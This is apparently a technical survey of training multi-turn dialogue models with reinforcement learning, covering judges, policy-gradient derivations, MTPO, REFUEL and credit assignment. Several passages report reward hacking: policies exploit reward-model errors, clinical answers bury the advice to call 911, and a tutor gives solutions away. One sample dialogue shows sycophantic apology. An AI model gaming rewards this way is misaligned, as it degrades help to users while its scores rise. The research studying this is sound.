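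A judge can also be useful for comparing systems and still be a noisy reward. The coherence judge in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* had a kappa of only 0.51, but it ranked systems correctly in 84% of the cases where people saw a significant difference, because its errors partly averaged out over many dialogues. Reinforcement learning uses the score of each conversation, so it needs more samples to average out the same errors, and more samples don't remove a consistent bias. In *ToolTurns*, model rankings by dialogue quality and by task completion had a correlation of only 0.23, so training for one may not improve the other much.

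### Training against the score

Accuracy on a fixed test set overstates how good a reward will be in training, because the policy changes to exploit the reward's mistakes. Anthropic tested this by splitting its comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. It then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores.

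LLM judges have the same weakness. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to write the next message in a human conversation, using a judge's score as the reward. The models became wordy and much less likely to produce what the person had said. In a blind comparison, their messages were never preferred to the real ones.

Many teams give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, to make its task more specific. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates a new rubric at every turn of an emotional-support conversation, because what the person needs changes as they talk. The judge still scores each reply immediately, so the score doesn't measure how the conversation turns out.

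How a rubric combines its points also matters. Suppose a rubric for a medical conversation gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of six pieces of general advice. A reply with all the advice but no mention of the ambulance scores 6, while one that only says to call an ambulance scores 5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this problem in clinical consultations. Training on the sum of points raised the model's rubric score but lowered its score on separate criteria written by physicians. In one response, the advice to call 911 came after 2,165 characters of other text. Grouping the same criteria so that they had to be met together recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost none.

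## How is the policy gradient computed from whole-conversation feedback?

Once a finished conversation has a score, the training algorithm has to turn it into changes in the model's parameters, $\theta$. The derivation starts from the probability of a whole trajectory, which is the product of the probabilities of all its messages:

$$P_\theta(\tau) = P(x_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{H-1}T(x_{t+1}\mid s_t,y_t).$$

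The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Applying this to the average reward gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the user's terms disappear from the gradient because they don't depend on $\theta$, leaving only the terms for the assistant's replies. Training therefore needs sample conversations with users, but no formula for how users behave.

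In this form, every reply in a conversation has the same multiplier, $r(\tau)$, which makes the estimate noisy. Averaging over the ways the conversation could continue after a reply replaces $r(\tau)$ with the Q-function. Subtracting the value function then leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible replies always add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The result is

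$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}A^{\pi}(s_t,y_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The user's terms also cancel in the KL penalty, which is why $J_{\text{multi}}$ has one penalty per turn. The penalty at turn 5 depends on the conversation so far, which the earlier replies influenced, so the Q-function at turn 2 has to include the expected penalties of later turns as well as the reward.

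### Masking the user's messages

In practice, developers store a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, with a mask $m_j$ that is 1 for each token the assistant wrote and 0 for every other token. PPO and GRPO then minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\sum_j m_j}\sum_j m_j\,\min\big(\rho_j A_j,\ \text{clip}(\rho_j,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_j\big),$$

where $A_j$ is the token's advantage and $\rho_j$ is its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that held the conversation. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good token's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 improves the loss, but raising it further brings no extra benefit.

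The model still reads the user's messages as context. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains agents against a learned simulated user, keeps both user messages and tool results in the history but excludes them from the loss.

Suppose the assistant asks which game the user means, the user replies "soccer", and the conversation scores well. Without the mask, the update would make the model more likely to answer its own question by writing "soccer". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends building the mask along with the conversation and stopping the program if the mask has the wrong length or covers no assistant tokens. *Tool-Star* (2025) tested masking on a 3-billion-parameter model that used several tools. When the researchers removed the mask from the tool results, the reward quickly collapsed to −1. This contrasts with earlier findings for a single tool,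 and the researchers suggest that feedback from several tools makes training less stable.

### Comparing conversations without scoring them

A learned reward gives each conversation a number, so the preferences it implies cannot form a cycle. Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* that the averaged preferences of a population often form one. Suppose one rater ranks three lessons A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can reproduce these majorities.

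Lang and colleagues, most of them at Google, therefore also derived a method that needs only the probability $\mathcal{P}$ that one finished conversation beats another. Its goal is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time once the KL penalties are counted. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side of a contest can do better by changing its own strategy. The method uses a preference-based Q-function, in which $\pi'$ is an opposing policy:

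$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s_t,y_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{P}(\tau\succ\pi') - \beta\sum_{t'=t}^{H}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)[s_{t'}]\ \Big|\ s_t,y_t\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(\tau\succ\pi')$ is the probability that conversation $\tau$ beats one that $\pi'$ generates from the same opening request. $\tau$ continues from the transcript $s_t$, but the conversation from $\pi'$ starts from the beginning.

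The football example shows why. As before, 60% of raters prefer a right guess to a conversation that opens with a question, and 90% prefer the question to a wrong guess. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 93% would then prefer a right guess to a wrong one. If the policy asks half the time and its guesses are right with probability 0.6, half of its conversations open with a question, 30% with a right guess and 20% with a wrong one. Leaving the KL penalty aside, a conversation that opens with a question beats a fresh one with probability

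$$0.5\times0.5 + 0.3\times0.4 + 0.2\times0.9 = 0.55.$$

The same sum gives 0.64 for a right guess and 0.17 for a wrong one, so guessing averages 0.45 and the policy should ask more often. If the opponent's conversation had also continued from the wrong guess, both sides would have had the same handicap, and the value after a wrong guess would have been 0.5, which hides how much the mistake hurt.

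### The self-play update

The algorithm, MTPO (multi-turn preference optimization), uses the current policy as its own opponent. Writing $k$ for the round of training and $\eta$ for the step size, it sets

$$\pi_{k+1}(y\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s)^{\beta\eta}\;\pi_k(y\mid s)^{1-\beta\eta}\;e^{\eta\,Q^{\pi_k,\pi_k}(s,y)}.$$

The first two factors keep the new policy close to the reference model and to the current policy. The third raises the probability of replies that lead to winning conversations. In the football example, if the policy starts at the reference model and $\eta = 1$, the probability of asking rises from 50% to 52.5% in the first round.

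Lang and colleagues prove that the policy approaches the equilibrium $\pi^*$. With $\eta_k = 2/(\beta(k+2))$, the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole conversations satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \frac{32\,H\,Q_{\max}^2}{\beta^2\,(k+1)},$$

where $Q_{\max}$ bounds the size of the Q-function. The guarantee covers the latest policy and not just an average of all the policies so far. However, it assumes that the algorithm knows the Q-function exactly and can update every transcript separately, which is impossible for a language model. The bound is also very loose. With ten turns and $\beta = 0.01$, one of the values the researchers tried, it takes at least 3.2 million rounds to bring the bound down to 1. Their models trained for 50,000 steps.

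Multi-turn RLHF has the same kind of convergence guarantee. It replaces $\mathcal{P}(\tau\succ\pi')$ in the Q-function with a learned Bradley–Terry reward $r(\tau)$, so the reward for a given conversation stays fixed, while in MTPO it falls as the opponent improves. In both methods, the model that stands in for the rater learns from a fixed set of comparisons before policy training and is not updated with new judgments afterwards.

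The two methods can produce different policies from the same votes. With the football votes, asking has the higher learned reward until a guess is 84% likely to be right, but guessing starts to win most direct comparisons with asking at 80%. At 82%, guessing wins 51% of these comparisons, but its average reward is 2.13, compared with 2.20 for asking. If the KL penalty were small enough to ignore, multi-turn RLHF would therefore learn to ask and MTPO would learn to guess.

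Wu and colleagues collect a preference at every turn instead of only at the end. They prove that one version of their method gets within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium in a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for MTPO. But the method adds up the preferences from all the turns, so if raters preferred an early answer to a clarifying question, asking the question would lower the score at that turn, and only later turns could make up the loss.

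### Why the critic gives one value per turn

Lang and colleagues used an approximation of MTPO for language models. For each opening request, the current policy generates two conversations, and the preference model estimates the probability that one beats the other. A critic network learns to predict the value function, and the policy gradient uses advantages computed from its predictions. They left out the factor that keeps each policy close to the previous one, arguing that the penalty for moving away from the reference model already makes training stable. The experiments therefore don't test the exact update covered by the theorem.

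The critic reads the transcript up to the user's latest message and outputs a single value, because the theory treats each reply as one action. In the football example, the value is 0.50 before the first reply and 0.17 after a wrong guess and the user's objection, so every token of the guess gets an advantage of −0.33.

A critic can predict one value per turn or one before every token, as PPO usually does for single replies. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Turn-PPO* why the token-level approach works less well over several turns. Within a reply, the next state is the current text plus one token that the model chose. Between replies, the next state also includes a block of outside text, such as a user's message or a web page. A token-level critic has to learn both kinds of step, which makes its estimates less accurate. With one value per turn, every state ends where the assistant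 is about to speak, and training takes the same amount of computation.

In the same study, training with GRPO, which needs no critic, often collapsed abruptly on an online shopping task and a box-pushing puzzle, especially when the model wrote long reasoning. PPO was more stable, and turn-level PPO did best. Both were agent tasks, in which the model interacted with a program instead of a person.

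Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, combined the two kinds of value, which Lang and colleagues had left to future research. The turn-level advantage sets the average credit for a reply, and the token-level advantages only redistribute it among the reply's tokens:

$$A_{t,j} = A_t^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\Big(A_{t,j}^{\text{tok}} - \frac{1}{L_t}\sum_{i=1}^{L_t}A_{t,i}^{\text{tok}}\Big),$$

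where $L_t$ is the number of tokens in the reply and $\alpha$ sets how much they can differ. Their method outperformed the other reinforcement learning methods on four agent benchmarks. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a critic with two layers gave higher success rates than one with 28, so the extra network can be quite cheap. They did not test it on conversations with users.

### The Education Dialogue experiment

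For their Education Dialogue task, Lang and colleagues first had Gemini Ultra write lessons of roughly 10 to 15 turns on topics such as photosynthesis and the Cold War. Each student had a preferred way of learning, such as class discussion or hands-on activities, that the teacher didn't know at first. Students might become rude, anxious or frustrated when taught differently. Lang and colleagues fine-tuned one T5 model on these lessons to play the teacher and another to play the student. They then sampled pairs of new lessons, had Gemini choose the better lesson in each pair, and trained the reward and preference models on its choices.

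Gemini's instructions described a good lesson as clear and enthusiastic, with an active student who feels comfortable asking questions. The instructions were explicitly about qualities other than whether the student understood the topic, so the preferences reflect how the lesson went rather than how much the student learned.

The best-performing version, MTPO-τ, plays against a blend of the current policy and the reference model. The researchers suggest that the blend helps because a policy that always does the same thing would produce two nearly identical lessons, and comparing them would reveal little. The table gives the share of comparisons in which Gemini Ultra preferred the first method's lessons.

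| Comparison | 770M parameters | 3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MTPO-τ over supervised fine-tuning | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| MTPO-τ over single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO-τ over multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The 95.1% may be slightly too high, since single-turn RLHF scores 6.9% in the reverse comparison in the same results, which would leave 93.1% for MTPO-τ.

One of the two single-turn RLHF baselines learned from Gemini's judgments of single replies, and the other from look-ahead labels, which came from playing both replies out to the end of the lesson. The look-ahead labels did not seem to help. With Flan-T5 XL as judge, the look-ahead baseline won only 48.5% of comparisons against the single-reply baseline. MTPO-τ beat the look-ahead baseline 63.4% of the time. Multi-turn RLHF beat it 59% of the time, but that result is less certain because the figure varied by about five points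 between training runs.

The researchers give two reasons why look-ahead labels also performed worse. First, the labels become outdated as the policy changes. Suppose the untrained teacher asks how the student likes to learn, then ignores the answer. The played-out lesson is no better, so the label marks the question as useless, even though it would help a teacher that had learned to adapt. Second, each label compares two replies to the same transcript, never lessons that took different paths. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no baseline refreshed its labels as the policy changed.

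Gemini Ultra wrote the original lessons, supplied the training preferences and judged the final comparisons in the table. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their goal as matching Gemini's preferences, not a human rater's. The results show that conversation-level training can match such a judge's preferences more closely than single-turn training, at least for small models and a simulated student. It is unknown whether real students would learn more from the lessons, or even prefer them.

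### Selling a car by preference

A second experiment used a task with an explicit reward. In Car Dealer, from the benchmark LMRL-Gym, one T5 model tries to sell a car at the highest possible price, and another plays the customer. A third model extracts the sale price from the conversation. The researchers compared reinforcement learning on the price itself with methods that used only information about which of two conversations had probably gone better. The table gives the average price-based reward over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than ±0.3.

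| Source of the training signal | Trained on a reward | MTPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prices or exact preferences | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| A model learned from preference data | 53.2 (RLHF) | 58.6 |

With exact feedback, MTPO scored close to the method that was given prices. With learned feedback, it beat RLHF by 5.4 points, even though the researchers had generated the preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula that RLHF assumes. They suggest that a model of preferences may generalize better than a model of rewards. However, MTPO scored higher with the learned preferences than with the exact ones, although exact preferences are the better signal. Differences of one or two points may therefore come from tuning, and only RLHF's lower score stands out.

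### Larger tutors trained with GRPO

Later work on conversations has used larger models, mostly with GRPO. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor, Qwen2.5, on maths problems with Llama 3.1 8B as the student. For each problem, GRPO compares eight complete dialogues. The reward is

$$r(\tau) = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda\,(1 - r_{\text{ped}}),$$

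where $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of the student's attempts that are correct after the dialogue, and $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if every LLM judgment finds the teaching acceptable and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.75$, a rejected dialogue after which the student gets 80% right earns only 0.05, while an accepted one with 30% right earns 0.30. The table shows results on 500 new problems. The first figure is the rise in the student's success rate after the dialogue, in percentage points.

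| Tutor | Rise in success | Dialogues that reveal the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Multi-turn DPO | 16.4 | 35.6% |
| GRPO, $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| GRPO, $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| GRPO, $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |

When the reward counted only the student's success, the tutor learned to give the answer away. The penalty largely prevented this, and the tutor still helped the student more than it had before training. But the student is a language model that can copy from the dialogue, and the researchers note that showing real learning would require a delayed test on new problems. The experiment also had no version trained on single replies with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't repeat the main comparison in Education Dialogue.

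*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter tutor and had experienced teachers blindly compare its dialogues with other models'. With ties counted as half a win, the tutor won 66.5% of comparisons with the model it started from, but only 42.9% with GPT-5.1 and 41.2% with Gemini 3 Flash. This is stronger evidence than an LLM judge's verdict, although the students in the dialogues were simulated. The 66.5% also includes the effect of earlier fine-tuning on a stronger model's dialogues, so it overstates what reinforcement learning alone contributed.

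PEARL's reward model scored each dialogue on eight qualities, such as accuracy and not revealing the answer. PEARL normalized each quality's scores within its group before averaging them, so that a quality whose scores varied widely could not dominate the average. Reinforcement learning first raised the average score from 81.5 to 88.6, but the dialogues grew from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds. A penalty for extra turns later brought them back to 6.9 rounds, with an average score of 92.9. These scores came from the reward model used in training, but a separate Gemini judge also rated the final tutor higher than the starting model (84.2 against 69.1).

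Several other projects use a similar method. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) gives a 7-billion-parameter tutor one point for each of five teaching qualities that a judge finds in the full conversation. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses the method as a baseline for training customer-service agents, applying one outcome-based advantage to every turn. Its own method adds a second advantage. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) instead averages ratings from each turn, and all its trained assistants scored higher on satisfaction than the untrained one.

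All these methods need new conversations after each update, which takes a lot of compute. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) used 32 GPUs and generated 32 conversations of up to seven rounds for every training prompt. Getting those 32 scores could take up to 224 assistant replies, plus a simulated user's message for each. The extra conversations don't guarantee an advantage over single-turn training on real histories. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that multi-turn GRPO could consistently match or beat single-turn training only when the simulated user was sufficiently human-like.

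## Is it enough to train on the last reply of a logged conversation?

Developers can reuse old conversations to avoid the cost of new ones. They cut a logged conversation off at a user message, treat everything up to that point as one long prompt, and train only the model's next reply. Any single-turn method then works unchanged. Nobody has to simulate a user, and the logs may contain messages that real people wrote.

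Training on supplied conversations improves models. *TurnWise* (2026) tested versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Preference training on single-turn data alone raised its win rate on multi-turn conversations from 10.0% to 37.4%. Adding multi-turn data raised win rates at every turn and slowed their decline as conversations got longer. But a strong model wrote the earlier assistant replies in this test, so that only the final reply would affect the score. The test therefore measures how well a model continues a strong model's conversation, which may differ from how well it continues its own.

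### Covariate shift in dialogue

Suppose a user wants to cover a floor of 8.47 m by 7.77 m with as few identical square tiles as possible. The largest tile that fits exactly is 7 cm wide, so the answer is 13,431 tiles. A small model mistakenly converts 7.77 m to 877 cm and gives a wrong number. The user doesn't notice and asks what would happen with 80 cm tiles. A good second reply would correct the width.

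If a stronger model wrote the training logs, it probably converted the width correctly. The small model then practises second replies only on histories with the right width, so training never rewards it for noticing this mistake. In use, it has to continue from histories unlike those it trained on. This mismatch is called covariate shift, and low error on the logged histories does not rule it out.

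*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* derives a limit on how much the shift can matter. Let $\varepsilon_t$ measure how much the trained policy's reply probabilities at turn $t$ differ from those of the policy that wrote the logs, averaged over the logged histories. The mismatch between the two policies' histories can grow by at most $\varepsilon_t$ at each turn. If $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward possible at any one turn, the policies' expected total rewards then satisfy

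$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{data}})| \le R_{\max}\sum_{t=1}^{H}(H-t+1)\,\varepsilon_t.$$

An early difference counts more because it affects every later turn. If $\varepsilon_t$ equals $\varepsilon$ at every turn, the sum is $15\varepsilon$ for five turns and $55\varepsilon$ for ten, which is why the paper describes errors as compounding quadratically.

The quadratic growth requires a reward at every turn. When the only reward comes at the end, as in the paper's experiments, only the mismatch at the last turn matters. The same argument then gives $R_{\max}\sum_t \varepsilon_t$, which is $5\varepsilon$ for five turns and $10\varepsilon$ for ten. The bound limits the difference in both directions, so it allows a large loss from training on logs but doesn't prove that one occurs.

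### REFUEL: comparing two continuations

Gao and colleagues designed their method, REFUEL, to train every turn on histories that the model produces itself. It builds each training example as follows:

1. Take an opening request from a dataset, and choose at random a conversation length $H$ and a turn $t$ to train.
2. Let the current policy $\pi_k$ and a simulated user hold the whole conversation. The transcript up to turn $t$ is $s_t$, the reply there is $y_t$, and the finished conversation is $\tau$.
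3. Go back to $s_t$, sample a second reply $y'_t$ from the same policy, and continue from there to the end, which gives $\tau'$.
4. Score both finished conversations with a reward model.

The method then fits the new policy $\pi_\theta$ by least squares:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_k(y_t\mid s_t)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y'_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_k(y'_t\mid s_t)}\right)-\big(r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big)\right)^2\right].$$

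Each logarithm measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of a reply. The update makes the difference between the two logarithms proportional to the difference between the final rewards, and the step size $\eta$ sets the scale.

The reward gap is noisy, since a good reply can lead to a bad conversation by chance, but it is right on average. The current policy and the same simulated user continue both conversations from $s_t$, so the expected value of $r(\tau)$ after reply $y_t$ is by definition $Q^{\pi_k}(s_t,y_t)$. The same holds for $y'_t$, and therefore

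$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(\tau)-r(\tau')\mid s_t,y_t,y'_t\big]=Q^{\pi_k}(s_t,y_t)-Q^{\pi_k}(s_t,y'_t).$$

Least squares fits the average of a noisy target, so with enough pairs it recovers the difference in Q-values. If the fit is exact, the new policy is $\pi_{k+1}(y\mid s)\propto\pi_k(y\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q^{\pi_k}(s,y)}$. This is the MTPO update with a reward in place of a win probability and without the factor that pulls the policy towards the reference model.

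MTPO needs a critic to estimate the value $V(s_t)$. In REFUEL the two replies share the same transcript, so $V(s_t)$ cancels when one Q-value is subtracted from the other. An example from the REFUEL paper shows why the difference is also easier to fit. Two replies both earn a reward of 1, but the model can represent only scores that are equal and opposite, such as +0.3 and −0.3. Its best estimate of both rewards is 0, which is off by 1 each time. But the difference between the rewards is 0, which the model can represent exactly.

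*Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF* keeps the single-turn update but uses a learned multi-turn Q-function as its reward model.

### One update with numbers

In the football example, suppose the policy is equally likely to ask which game the user means or to guess, and a guess is right with probability 0.6. Suppose also that $\eta=1$ and the two sampled replies are a question, whose conversation scores 0.8, and a wrong guess, whose conversation scores 0.4. The target is then +0.4. Before the update, both logarithms are 0, so the squared error is 0.16. Fitting this pair alone would raise the probability of asking from 50% to about 60%, because $\ln(0.60/0.50)-\ln(0.40/0.50)\approx 0.4$.

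If the guess turns out right, its conversation scores 1.0, the target is −0.2, and fitting the pair alone would lower the probability of asking to 45%. Over many such pairs the average target is

$$0.6\times(-0.2)+0.4\times0.4=0.04,$$

which equals the true difference in Q-values, 0.80 − 0.76. The probability of asking therefore rises to 51%.

Although most pairs favor the guess, the update still moves towards asking because it uses the size of the reward difference in each pair. The DPO baselines in the paper's experiments use the rewards only to pick which reply is preferred, so here they would learn to guess.

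REFUEL has no critic, so it has to generate more text. With conversation lengths drawn evenly from one to five turns, each pair requires an average of five assistant replies and three simulated user messages. Training on the last reply of a logged conversation requires generating only two replies and no simulated user messages.

### Whose history, and which turn?

REFUEL differs from the shortcut by using the model's own histories and training on every turn. Gao and colleagues tested each change separately with REBEL, their earlier single-turn method, which uses the same regression. All versions started from Llama 3 8B and used conversations of up to five turns from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems. Llama 3.1 70B played the user, and a reward model scored each finished conversation. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's dialogues with the starting model's. The table shows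 the percentage of comparisons each trained model won.

| Turns trained | Histories | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply (REBEL) | Logged | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Last reply (REBEL) | Own | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| All turns (REBEL) | Logged | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| All turns (REFUEL) | Own | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

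Each change added about 2.7 points to the average, and both together added 5.1. REFUEL did worse than the shortcut on the first turn but was about 10 points ahead on the fourth and fifth.

With 500 test dialogues, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so either 2.7-point gain could be chance. The overall pattern is more convincing, because using the model's own histories or training on all turns also raised the average when the researchers ran the same three REBEL variants with DPO and with RLOO, a policy gradient method. But all the experiments used the same judge and simulated user, so a bias in either would affect all of them.

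The two kinds of history also differ in length, which complicates the comparison. In the logged data, 54% of conversations had one turn and only 3% had five, while the model's own conversations were spread evenly over the five lengths. Some of the improvement at later turns may therefore come from more training on long conversations, regardless of who wrote them. An appendix to the paper weights each turn's win rate by how common that length was in the method's training data. The shortcut then averages 55.6%, compared with 54.2% for last-reply training on the model's own histories and 56.6% for REFUEL. A test on logged conversations resampled to have the same lengths would show how much it matters who wrote the histories.

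GPT-4's preferences also don't guarantee correct answers. The floor-tile problem comes from the paper's sample dialogues, and the model that read 7.77 m as 877 cm was trained with REFUEL. It answered 933 tiles and kept the wrong width through all five turns. The researchers present the dialogue as an improvement because it avoids redundant calculations, but none of the five models they show reached the correct answer of 13,431. In this case, training on its own histories had not taught the model to catch its mistake. The simulated user gave it little help, since it was told only to think of the next question to ask and wasn't given a goal or the right answer.

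The paper's abstract highlights that the 8-billion-parameter model beat Llama 3.1 70B in long dialogues, meaning the fourth and fifth turns, where REFUEL led by 4.2 and 3.2 points. Over all five turns, the larger model averaged 61.2% and REFUEL averaged 56.6%. The researchers did not compare REFUEL with methods that train a critic, such as MTPO, because of the memory a critic needs.

### When the user's questions are written in advance

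Gao and colleagues also ran a version without a simulated user, taking the user's messages from existing dialogues. These messages stayed the same whatever the assistant wrote, but the model still had to continue from its own earlier replies. The table gives win rates against the starting model, again judged by GPT-4 but this time on whole dialogues. Anthropic HH is the public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness conversations.

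| Turns trained | Histories | Anthropic HH | UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply (REBEL) | Logged | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| Last reply (REBEL) | Own | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| All turns (REBEL) | Logged | 78.6 | 34.4 |
| All turns (REFUEL) | Own | 82.8 | 79.6 |

All the methods here used the same scripted conversations, so differences in length are less of a concern. Changing only the histories for last-reply training gained 0.6 points on one dataset and 3.0 on the other, both again within the noise. On UltraInteract, REFUEL's 9-point lead over training on only the last reply of a logged conversation is well outside the noise.

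On UltraInteract, the model trained on all turns of logged histories lost to the untrained model about two times in three. The RLOO version did about as badly, with a 33.3% win rate. Gao and colleagues generally attribute the weakness of logged histories to the mismatch between training and test conversations. That can't fully explain these losses, because training on only the last reply also used logged histories and had a 70.4% win rate.

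The scripts may have made the mismatch worse. Some user messages in UltraInteract criticize particular steps in the logged reply. In one sample dialogue, the user objects that the model counted 12 pm to 1 pm as 3 hours, when it had written 1 hour, and the model apologizes anyway. When training replaces a reply in the middle of a logged conversation, the next message may criticize a reply that is no longer there, and the final reward is then a poor measure of the new one. Last-reply training avoids this because no message follows the reply it scores. REFUEL doesn't avoid it, but its training conversations have the same misfit between replies and user messages as the test conversations.

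### Own histories depend on the simulated user

A model that trains on conversations it helped produce is exposed to its own mistakes, but also to those of whoever plays the user. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on either logged histories or its own. In conversations about maths problems, accuracy was 85.0% with logged histories and 89.3% with the model's own, although the second figure varied by 3.4 points across three runs.

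On document editing, by contrast, training on logged histories worked better at first. It raised BLEU, which scores the overlap between the edited document and a target text, from 32.2 to 33.8, while training on the model's own histories lowered it to 26.1. The researchers attribute the drop to the simulated user, a prompted 7-billion-parameter model, having found that such simulators tend to accept bad work or reveal the target too early. After they fine-tuned the simulator on conversations in which a much larger model had played the user, training on the model's own histories reached a BLEU of 34.6 and an accuracy of 91.5%. Its 0.8-point BLEU advantage over logged histories on editing was smaller than the variation between runs.

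*DRIFT* tries to get the benefit of the model's own histories without generating new conversations at every update. It samples conversations once from a fixed reference model and weights them differently in training. If the reference is the model before training, these conversations contain its original mistakes, such as a misread width, but not new ones that training introduces.

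## How is credit for the outcome divided among the turns?

Even a model that trains on its own conversations usually gets only one score per conversation. If every turn gets that score, a confusing guess early in a conversation that ends well is rewarded as much as the later reply that rescued the conversation. Confusing guesses also turn up in conversations that end badly, so the error averages out, but only over many samples. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which replies deserve credit or blame for the outcome.

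*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* points out that when every conversation in a GRPO group gets the same final reward, every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, even if some of the conversations contained much better questions than others.

### One conversation, three kinds of credit

If a judge scores the three turns of a conversation 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, whole-conversation credit gives every turn the total, 1.6. Reward-to-go gives each turn only the rewards from that turn onwards, so the turns get 1.6, 1.5 and 0.9. If the conversation instead gets a single reward of 1.0 at the end, each turn's credit can be the change in a value function's prediction over that turn, with the final reward used as the value after the last turn. If the predictions before the three turns were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, the turns get −0.1, 0.3 and 0.3.

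| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Whole-conversation credit | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Reward-to-go | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Value before the turn (final reward 1.0) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Change in value | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Reward-to-go leaves out rewards that came before a reply, since the reply couldn't have influenced them. This reduces noise without biasing the gradient. However, a weak first turn can still get the most credit, because it has the most conversation ahead of it. The training algorithm therefore has to subtract the reward that conversations typically earn over the same remaining turns. When the only reward comes at the end, reward-to-go doesn't help, because every turn still gets the full reward.

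The changes in value add up to 0.5, the rise from 0.5 to 1.0, because the intermediate values cancel. An assistant can't earn more of this credit by adding turns, as it could by collecting a positive score for each one. If the value function is exact, the credit is also right on average, since

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)\mid s_t,y_t\big] = Q^\pi(s_t,y_t)-V^\pi(s_t) = A^\pi(s_t,y_t).$$

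The credit given to a turn is still noisy in a single conversation. The −0.1 could come from a poor reply or from a user who misread a good one.

### Splitting one rating among the turns

People who rate a conversation usually give it one score. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation with Local Implicit* *Multimodal Feedback*, present GELI, which learns to split that score. It trains a reward model $r_\theta$ so that its scores for the individual turns add up to the rating $R(\tau)$ of the whole conversation:

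$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}} = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\Big(R(\tau)-\sum_t r_\theta(s_t,y_t)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The data came from 1,656 video conversations between pairs of people, who afterwards rated how positive or negative they had felt. The conversations lasted 31 minutes on average, so the method estimates each sum from a random sample of turns.

Many different splits have the same sum, so this loss alone barely constrains the scores of individual turns. In practice, the reward model gave nearly every turn a similar score. The researchers therefore added a second target, which was 1 if a classifier detected a positive expression on the listener's face after the turn and 0 otherwise. The finished reward model takes only text as input, so it can score replies without video.

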